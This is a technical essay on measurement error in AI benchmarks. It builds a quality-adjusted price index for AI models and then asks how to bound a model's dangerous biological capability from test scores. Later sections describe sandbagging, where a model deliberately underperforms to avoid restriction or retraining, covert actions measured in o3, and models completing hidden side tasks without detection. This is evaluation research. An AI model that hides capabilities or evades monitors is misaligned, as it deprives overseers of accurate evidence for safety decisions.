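METR's own range for the noise allows a crude correction. If the error in human times could account for up to 60% of the horizon, multiplying the lower end of the horizon's confidence interval by 0.4 gives a bound of about 2 hours for Opus 4.6. This bound is cautious, and it is measured in the working time of METR's contractors, so it needs no adjustment for how fast other people work. It assumes that METR caught the cheating runs and that the success curve is about right for tasks of a few hours, where the suite has many more tasks.

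## A price index for AI: using an estimated capability in a regression

A price index measures how prices change for goods of constant quality. AI developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and usually release a better one at a similar price, so buyers get more for their money. To capture this, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, regresses the posted prices of AI models on their estimated capability. Capability is an explanatory variable measured with error, as permanent income was for Friedman.

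The data run from January 2025 to July 2026 and cover text and code models that companies sell by the token (a short piece of text). An index that follows each model's own price fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. The quality-adjusted index that Zhu specified in advance fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. Under other treatments of measurement error and other choices of benchmarks, the decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year in logs.

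### Two stages

The first stage estimates capability from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks:

log[s / (1 − s)] = a(θ − d) + ε

Here s is a model's score as a proportion, θ is its capability, and d and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The curve is the same as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the error ε is on the log-odds scale and has the same standard deviation for every benchmark. A score of 99% therefore measures capability as precisely as a score of 50%. In Epoch's noise model, the error in capability is about five times as large at 99% as at 50%, so Zhu's standard errors are probably too small for models near the top of many benchmarks.

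Zhu puts old and new models on a common scale by fitting ten anchor benchmarks first, then holding their parameters fixed while estimating everything else. This stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in the anchors affects all of it.

The second stage is the price regression:

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + error

Here p is a model's posted price in month t, and the gradient β is how much the log price rises with each standard deviation of capability. The month effect δ_t tracks the price of constant capability. Zhu fits this regression in overlapping 13-month windows and joins up the last monthly change from each. Within a window, the estimates satisfy an exact identity:

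change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, and their average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year. With a gradient of 1.0, the index changes by about 0.07 − 1.0 = −0.93 a year. With a gradient of 0.5, it changes by about −0.43, and with a gradient of zero, it rises by 0.07. Independent errors in the capability estimates mostly cancel in the monthly averages, but they bias the estimated gradient toward zero, which makes the decline look too small.

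### Three treatments of the error

The standard error s of a model's estimated capability has a median of 0.135 but ranges from 0.033 to 3.337, mainly because some models were tested on far fewer benchmarks than others. The simplest approach ignores these standard errors and treats each point estimate θ̂ as the true capability.

Regression calibration replaces the estimate with the expected true value given the estimate:

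calibrated θ = μ + λ(θ̂ − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average capability of a group of similar models, and τ² is the variance of true capability around that average. In Zhu's main version, the group consists of models whose prices first appear in the same month, and τ² is 0.275. Suppose the group average is 1.0 and three models all have an estimated capability of 2.0:

| Model | Standard error s | λ | Calibrated capability |
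|---|---|---|---|
| Typical precision | 0.135 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Imprecise | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Least precise in the data | 3.337 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

For the imprecise model, s² is 0.64, so λ = 0.275 / 0.915 = 0.30 and the calibrated value is 1.0 + 0.30 × 1.0 = 1.30.

Regression calibration uses the shrinkage formula from the section on the Epoch index for a different purpose. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) explains that the error left in the calibrated value is Berkson error, which does not bias the slope of a linear regression if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the error is non-differential, meaning that once true capability is known, the estimate gives no further information about price. This assumption fails if sellers set prices partly by published benchmark scores, because a score that is high by chance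 can then raise the price.

Plausible values, the third treatment, are random draws from the posterior distribution of each model's capability. Education researchers developed them for surveys in which each pupil answers only a few questions. Zhu draws 20 values per model, calculates the index 20 times and averages the results. The variance of the average includes the variation between draws, so the interval reflects some of the uncertainty about capability.

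Plausible values describe a population well. In *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*, Jacob and Rothstein (2016) note that the variance of plausible values across students matches the variance of true ability in a large sample, while unshrunk estimates vary too much and posterior means too little. But they warn that plausible values give biased results in essentially every analysis of several variables that would interest an economist.

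### Why draws made without prices flatten the gradient

Suppose two AI models have the same benchmark scores, but one costs ten times as much. If prices rise with capability, the expensive model is probably more capable. Capability draws based only on the scores have the same distribution for both models, so they leave out part of the relation between price and capability that the regression is meant to estimate.

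The problem also occurs in medical research, where analysts fill in missing measurements with random draws. *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) describes a cardiovascular risk model in which cholesterol appeared unrelated to disease. One main reason was that its developers had not used the disease outcome when they filled in missing cholesterol values.

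A simple case shows how the treatments should compare. Let true capability have a variance of 0.275, every estimate a standard error of 0.3, and the true gradient be 1. The estimated gradient is the covariance of the regressor with true capability, divided by the regressor's variance:

| Capability used in the regression | Variance | Covariance with true capability | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
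| Point estimate | 0.365 | 0.275 | 0.75 |
| Calibrated estimate | 0.207 | 0.207 | 1.00 |
| Draw that uses the true spread of capability as its prior | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.75 |
| Draw centred on the point estimate (flat prior) | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.60 |

Averaging the results of 20 draws doesn't help, because every draw has the same bias.

In Zhu's data, the gradient from plausible values was typically 0.61 times the gradient from point estimates. Draws centred on the point estimate would lower the gradient in this way, because they add more noise to an estimate that is already noisy. Zhu's draws are probably of this kind, since Zhu fits the score equation by maximum likelihood. Draws with a correct prior would not lower the gradient, since in the table they give the same gradient as the point estimate. With equal standard errors, a ratio of 0.61 would require s to be about 0.7, far above the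 median of 0.135, but a few very imprecise models could have a similar effect.

### A puzzle in the calibrated results

According to the table, regression calibration should give the steepest gradient, but in Zhu's results the median gradient is 1.00 with point estimates, 0.82 with calibration and 0.56 with plausible values. Under classical, non-differential error, the corrected gradient would be flatter than the uncorrected one only by chance. Zhu reports the order without treating it as a warning, and says the data do not show which treatment is correct.

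One likely cause is that the calibration uses the entry month. Boe and colleagues stress that any variable in the calibration equation must also be in the outcome regression if it has its own relation to the outcome. In their example of potassium intake and high blood pressure, leaving one such variable out of the outcome regression moved the odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.90, much closer to no effect. A model's entry month has its own relation to price, because newer models offer more capability for the same money.

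For example, suppose two older models have estimated capabilities of 0 and 1, and two newer ones have 1 and 2. In each pair, the less capable model has a log price of 1 and the more capable one has a log price of 2. A regression on all four gives a gradient of 0.5. Calibrating with λ = 0.5 moves each estimate halfway toward its pair's average. The gradient then falls to 0.4, because calibration halves the differences within pairs, which affect price, but preserves the difference between pairs, which does not.

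Adding the entry month to the price regression would fix this, but the regression would then compare only models of the same age. The month effects would no longer include the gains from new models, which the index is meant to measure. Boe and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in nutrition research. Body mass index helps predict how much people actually eat, but adjusting for it may remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

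Zhu also tried calibration toward a single average for all models, without using the entry month. This gave a decline of 0.63 a year, still slower than the 0.89 from point estimates, so the entry month can't be the whole explanation. Rarely tested models may have a different relation between price and capability, or their standard errors may be wrong.

### Testing the anchors for differential functioning

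A benchmark functions differently if equally capable models from different groups get different scores on it. To test for this, Zhu adds a term to the score equation:

log[s / (1 − s)] = a(θ − d − γc) + ε

Here c marks the models' release period, and γ is the extra difficulty of the benchmark for models from that period. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with a capability of 1 has an expected score of 73%. If γ is −0.5 for newer models, a newer model with the same capability has an expected score of 82%. A likelihood ratio test checks whether including γ improves the fit by more than chance would. Scores bunch together near 100%, which could look like a difference between periods, so Zhu first allows for a curved relation between capability and score.

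Zhu had planned to compare models from before and after each benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have trained on it. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly all the models. A second test, comparing models by release year, was possible for nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

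The flags are consistent with contamination but don't prove it. Models from different years also differ in training methods, and model developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores and 19% of the others. A flag can also mean that a benchmark became relatively harder for newer models. The test compares scores on each benchmark with a capability estimate based partly on the same benchmarks. If contamination raised newer models' scores equally on all of them, the estimated capabilities would include the increase and the test would not detect it.

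None of the three treatments corrects for contamination, because the error it causes is non-classical. Contamination probably inflates newer models' scores most, and newer models tend to be more capable, so the error is correlated with true capability. The standard error s reflects how widely scores scatter around the fitted curves. An error that raises many of a model's scores together adds little to s, so λ stays close to 1 and calibration leaves the inflated estimate almost unchanged.

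### Same ranking, half the decline

Zhu refitted the capability scale without the six flagged anchors and recalculated the index for the same 496 models. The two sets of capability estimates ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The annual declines in log price, with 95% intervals, were:

| Treatment | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
|---|---|---|
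| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The decline shrank by more than half with point estimates and with calibration. The reductions were 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) and 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) respectively, both clearly above zero. With plausible values, the reduction was 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67), and the interval included zero. This reduction was smaller because plausible values had already flattened the gradient.

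The index can change this much because the price regression depends on the distances between models as well as on their order. Suppose models A and B are on sale and a better model, C, enters at the same price as B:

| | Log price | Capability, scale 1 | Capability, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Model C (new) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Log price for C implied by A and B | | 2 | 1.25 |
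| Measured fall in log price | | 1 | 0.25 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, but the measured fall is four times as large on scale 1. Multiplying every capability by the same number would not change the measured fall, because the gradient would be divided by that number. Contamination distorts the index when it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

In Zhu's data, removing the flagged anchors hardly changed the average gain in capability over the whole period, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it roughly halved the median gradient, from 1.00 to 0.48 using point estimates. The drop was largest in the first 13-month window (1.24 to 0.27) and much smaller in the last (0.63 to 0.49).

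The lower figures aren't reliable corrections. The six flagged benchmarks account for 1,026 of the 4,605 scores, so the new scale may be noisier without them, and noise also flattens the gradient. Calibration should correct for that noise, and the calibrated gradient halved too, but the puzzle above is a reason not to rely on it. The remaining anchors aren't clearly sound either. Zhu's planned before-and-after test was possible for only three anchors, WeirdML, the OTIS mock mathematics exam and METR's time horizons, and it flagged all three, which remain in the reduced set. Only MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, has no flag from either test, and it narrowly passed the only one that could be run on it (p = 0.059).

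### What the intervals leave out

Zhu computes intervals with a bootstrap that resamples endpoints 4,000 times, where an endpoint is one model's listing with one provider. When using calibration, Zhu calculates the adjusted capabilities once and keeps them fixed, so the interval reflects only the sampling of prices. The interval for the point estimate has the same limitation. Boe and colleagues found that ignoring uncertainty in the calibration made the standard error 11% too small in their potassium data, and they expect a larger effect when calibration data are scarcer.

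The interval from plausible values reflects uncertainty about capability, which is why it is the widest of the three with all the anchors. But it is centred on an estimate that Zhu knows is biased toward a slower decline.

Resampling endpoints also treats them as independent. The price data that Zhu matched to capability estimates contain 701 endpoints but 500 models, and every endpoint for a model shares the same error in estimated capability. Developers also price related models together. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released together, account for about 43% and 21% of the index's fall in September 2025, its largest monthly movement. Resampling whole models or developers would probably give wider intervals.

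The estimated rate also depends on which months are included. February and September 2025 account for half of the decline in the pre-specified index, and starting one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported a rate of 0.73. Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived pages, so much of the apparent fall came from the change of source. The median price change among models with prices in both July and August was zero. The bootstrap interval for the longer period, 0.31 to 1.12, did not reveal this problem.

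A cautious reader could combine the six intervals in the table into one range, from a rise of 0.17 a year to a fall of 1.19. This range has at least 95% coverage if at least one of the six intervals does. But all six could fall short, since they rely on the same score equation and the same months. If measurement error is classical and the capability scale is sound, the true decline could be faster than the point estimate.

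### Estimating scores and prices together

A joint model estimates capability and its relation to price in one step. Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive Inference Using Latent Variables with Covariates*, develop this approach for ability and wages. Applied to AI prices, it would combine three parts:

p(scores, price | month) = ∫ p(price | θ, month) × p(scores | θ) × p(θ | month) dθ

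The parts are the price regression, the score equation and the distribution of capability among the models on sale in a given month. The integral averages over every value a model's capability might have.

The price then helps to estimate the model's capability. For the imprecise model in the calibration example, the scores and group average gave an estimate of 1.30. Suppose the gradient is 1 and prices scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 0.8. A price typical of a capability of 2.0 would raise the estimate to 1.46, and a price typical of 0.5 would lower it to 1.12. Using the price in this way restores the link between price and capability that is missing from draws based on the scores alone. The joint model also carries uncertainty about each model's capability into the index, giving less weight to imprecise estimates.

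Adding prices to the data used to draw the plausible values would not be enough to prevent bias. Schofield and colleagues analysed the wages of 4,950 American men using a literacy survey whose plausible values already took account of wages and hundreds of other variables. The estimated effect of literacy was almost the same with plausible values as with their joint model (0.247 and 0.256). But the remaining gap in log wages between Black and white men was 0.140 with plausible values and 0.083 with the joint model. The bias arises when the model used to draw the plausible values does not match the regression, and it can affect the other coefficients more than the one on ability. In a price index, the other coefficients are the month effects that make up the index.

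A joint model needs strong assumptions of its own:

- Given a model's capability, its scores must be unrelated to its release date and its price. The test for differential functioning rejected the first part of this for six of nine anchors. Zhu's γ terms could be added to the joint model, but some benchmarks would still have to be free of such shifts, because a shift common to all of them looks the same as a change in capability.
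- The price equation must have the right form. If customers also pay for speed or a trusted brand, the joint model may mistake these for capability and adjust its estimates to fit.
- The distribution of capability must be roughly right, especially for models with few scores, whose estimates depend on it most.

The resulting capability estimates would also be unsuitable for most other purposes. Jacob and Rothstein describe a similar problem in the main US survey of school achievement, which uses pupils' backgrounds to make its estimates more precise, so a Black pupil and a white pupil who give identical answers can receive different scores. In a joint model of AI prices, a cheap model would get a lower capability estimate than an expensive one with the same benchmark results. This is appropriate for estimating the price regression, but a safety evaluator should not conclude that a model is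 less dangerous because it is cheap.

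## Ruling out a dangerous capability from test scores

A safety evaluator may only need to know whether a model's capability is below a level that its developer treats as dangerous. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, had not reached CB-2.

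### The evidence behind the judgement

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes test results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Teams used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

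Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this kind of testing would predict a sudden jump in capability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows how little of the decision rests on numerical scores. Anthropic had set levels of "notable capability" for its automated tests, and the model exceeded most of them:

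| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result | Level of notable capability |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 58% | 22.1%, the average for experts |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Predicting the function of RNA sequences | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | 75th percentile of 57 participants |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Above the level | Score of a specialised protein model |

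The main exception was a test of whether the model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether the designs would work and plans to drop the test.

Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for its decision, and it relied heavily on work with human experts. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic listed four disqualifying weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature, and poor technical calibration, such as unhedged guesses and impractical plans.

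In a separate exercise, two teams with plant disease specialists and three teams of general microbiologists each used the model to design defences against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, but the exercise was too small to show whether the model had closed the expertise gap. If specialists had no advantage, their teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that result would have been weak evidence of a gap.

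Anthropic wrote that it held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", but it did not give a probability or an interval. Doing so would have been difficult because the threshold describes what a team could achieve rather than a point on any test's scale.

### Why the upper bound has to be below the threshold

Suppose the threshold for a dangerous capability could be put on a scale, at 75 out of 100. One possible rule is to declare a model safe unless its score is significantly above 75. This rule counts a lack of strong evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A model that scores 80 with a standard error of 4 would pass, because 80 is only 1.25 standard errors above the threshold. The rule also makes less precise tests easier to pass. On a test of 25 questions, where the standard error might be 8 points, a model would have to score more than 88 to fail.

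A claim that the model is below the threshold needs the opposite rule:

score + 1.645 × standard error < 75

The left side is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. If the model's true capability is 75 or more and the errors are normal with mean zero, the model passes at most 5% of the time. A noisier test now makes passing harder, so the developer has a reason to test more.

Some safe models will fail. With a standard error of 2, a model whose true capability is 70 passes about 80% of the time, and one at 73 passes only about 26%. How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer that restricts a safe model loses revenue and useful research, but those losses are much smaller than the harm from a new biological weapon.

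Anthropic's argument is slightly different because it relies on the model lacking a necessary ingredient. If developing a new weapon requires both original ideas and good strategic judgement, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out the capability. But an evaluator who tests several ingredients and relies on whichever looks weakest has several chances to be wrong. If the model is exactly at the dangerous level on each of four ingredients and the test errors are independent, at least one 95% upper bound falls below its threshold 19% of the time. Using a 98.75% bound for each ingredient reduces this to 5%.

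### Weak elicitation

The upper bound assumes that errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Some errors in capability tests only lower it. If u is the amount by which a test understates capability, then:

score = θ − u + e, with u ≥ 0

Asking more questions shrinks the random error e and leaves u unchanged. (Contamination raises scores, so it makes a model harder to clear.)

One source of understatement is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators failed to get the model's best performance. They may have written poor instructions, set a tight time limit or lacked useful software. Anthropic's tests show several signs of this. For its work with experts on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards, because the finished model tended to refuse dangerous requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspected that it was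 somewhat worse than the finished model on the weaknesses that decided its assessment. Better prompts and software partly fixed those weaknesses, but the lack of ideas and knowledge remained. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that came from products and tools, not necessarily from the model.

More time and information can also raise scores. In the standard RNA test, models had two hours of computing time and a million tokens. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a day, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model, its results improved on every measure. A well-resourced team would probably spend more than a day.

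Small changes in test procedure can also change scores. After Anthropic updated the virology question test to support newer models' thinking settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Using a different harness changed one model's Terminal-Bench score by 22 points, as an earlier section described.

### Deliberate underperformance

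A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would have to recognise the test and have some reason to fail it, such as believing that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. A model that could answer 75% of the questions would score 62% if it deliberately got only about one in six of those wrong.

The resulting error is non-classical. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests and at making deliberate mistakes look natural, so u may grow with θ. The limit chosen for u has to hold for a model at or above the dangerous level, so evidence that weaker models tried their best is only partly relevant.

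Evaluators rarely see deliberate underperformance in ordinary use. Anthropic found no instances when it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. As with safety tests that find no failures, a count of zero puts an upper bound only on the frequency of behaviours that the monitor can recognise.

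Such behaviour is more common in scenarios designed to provoke it. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, a category that includes failing a test on purpose, 13% of the time. Training against such actions lowered the rate to 0.4%, but part of the drop may have occurred because the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a model would hide a biological capability, because the rate depends heavily on the situation.

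*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which then underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training was better than questioning at detecting sandbagging. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the underperforming models returned to full performance, but some honest models' scores also rose.

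### A range instead of a point

We can learn only θ − u from the score, so even an unlimited number of questions would not determine θ. This problem is called partial identification, and Frisch's bounds on a regression slope are another example of it. Charles Manski developed the modern approach to such problems, which starts with what we can conclude from the data without strong assumptions and then adds assumptions one at a time.

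Refusals are the easiest case. Suppose a model scores 62% on a long test and refuses 4% of the questions, which count as wrong. If it had answered them, it could have got anywhere from none to all of them right, so its score without refusals lies between 62% and 66%, whatever the reason it refused. Weak elicitation and deliberate mistakes are less visible in the responses, so limiting their effect requires outside information.

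Say that an evaluator can defend a limit of 10 points on the total understatement. With unlimited questions, a score of 62 would then mean a capability between 62 and 72. With a limited number of questions, both ends of that range are uncertain. Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 how to construct a confidence interval for the true value when the data identify only a range. For a score x with standard error s and a maximum understatement Δ, the interval is:

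x − c·s to x + Δ + c·s, where Φ(c + Δ/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is zero, c is the usual 1.96, because the interval can miss the true value on either side. If Δ is large compared with s, the true value can be near only one end of the range at a time, so c falls to 1.645. Using 1.645 in every case would reduce coverage to 90% when Δ is zero. Adjusting c keeps coverage at 95% or more wherever the true value lies in the range, provided that the limit Δ is correct.

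For the safety claim, only the upper end matters, and the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is always 1.645. With a score of 62 and a standard error of 2, the results are:

| Largest possible understatement | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound | Below 75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 to 65.9 | 65.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 58.5 to 66.5 | 66.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 58.7 to 70.3 | 70.3 | Yes |
| 10 | 58.7 to 75.3 | 75.3 | No |

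If we account only for sampling error, the upper bound is about 9.7 points below the threshold. The claim therefore holds only if the scores understate the model's capability by less than that, and it fails if we allow for an understatement of up to 10 points.

Four times as many questions would halve the standard error and raise the largest tolerable understatement to 11.4 points. Unlimited questions would raise it to only 13. If the understatement could be larger than that, the evaluator has to improve elicitation.

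### From a test score to harm

The threshold of 75 also needs a justification, because the danger comes from what people could do with the model, while the test only measures its answers to written questions. Checking a proxy, such as a test score, against the outcome it stands for is called validation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data for this.

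Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first, with 76 people, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

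The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to language models did so, and five without it. The table shows success rates with and without models, and their ratio:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled analysis | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
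| A typical task, pooled analysis | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It is a Bayesian model that combines evidence from all five tasks, and its intervals are credible intervals.

The difference in the main outcome was far from significant (P = 0.759), but this doesn't rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, and all three intervals contain that ratio. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The published intervals exclude a tripling of the success rate, at least for these models and participants, but they don't exclude a doubling, which a regulator might consider dangerous.

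Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and people with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into more completed tasks.

By mid-2025, leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues conclude that those tests may overestimate how much models help in practice. One reason may be that models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But elicitation may have been weak here too, since participants had only four hours of training and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image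 for analysis. People who used models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, although this comparison is also inconclusive because the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73.

The trial supports Anthropic's decision not to treat high automated scores as proof of danger. A claim of safety requires evidence that low-scoring models give little practical help, which the trial cannot provide because it used only high-scoring models. It also cannot show how practical help rises with the score, because it made only one comparison, between participants with models and participants without. Measuring that would take several trials, or one trial with separate groups using models at different score levels.

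The study by Hong and colleagues also concerns beginners following known techniques, which is close to the CB-1 scenario, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams and new weapons. The models in the study were more than a year older than Mythos 5.2, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

If we could estimate the dangerous score from validation data, that estimate would have its own error. Suppose the estimate is 75 with a standard error of 3, and its error is independent of the error in the model's score. The gap between the threshold and the model's score is still 13 points, but the gap's standard error is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6, so the largest tolerable understatement falls from 9.7 to 7.1 points.

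### Can anyone justify the limit?

A sceptic would say that the calculation still depends on a judgement about how much capability could be hidden. The example passes with a limit of 9 and fails with a limit of 10, and nobody can measure hidden capability that precisely, so a developer that wants to release a model can find reasons to choose 9. The 95% covers only the sampling error, not the choice of limit. Mowshowitz already describes such assessments as "a function of vibes", and a formula could make them look more scientific than they are.

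Leaving out the limit still involves a judgement, because a developer who reports an upper bound of 65.3 has assumed an understatement of zero, which is the least believable value. Reporting the break-even value of 9.7 is more informative than choosing a limit, because outsiders can compare it with the evidence. The claim would still hold after a 4-point shift from a change in test settings, but not after a 22-point shift from a different harness.

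Evidence can narrow the limit on how far a score understates capability, but most of it shows only the minimum. If better prompts raise a score by 6 points, the original score was at least 6 points too low. Training the model on the task is more persuasive, since it restored full performance in the auditing game, but it requires correct examples. Evaluators have these for virology questions with known answers, but not for inventing a new weapon, and producing them would be dangerous. A numerical limit is therefore defensible for some written tests, but for CB-2 itself it would still depend largely on expert opinion.

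Who makes this judgment also matters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Outsiders could also set the limit before anyone sees the scores, which would remove the temptation to choose 9.

A developer can also make the decision depend less on the limit by adding safeguards before it is sure a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company judged that model to be below CB-2 but released it with the expanded biological safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit by setting warning levels below the main threshold, based on how far a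 model removes particular bottlenecks. In the example, a warning level at 65 would trigger extra safeguards even if the understatement were zero, because the upper bound would then be 65.3.
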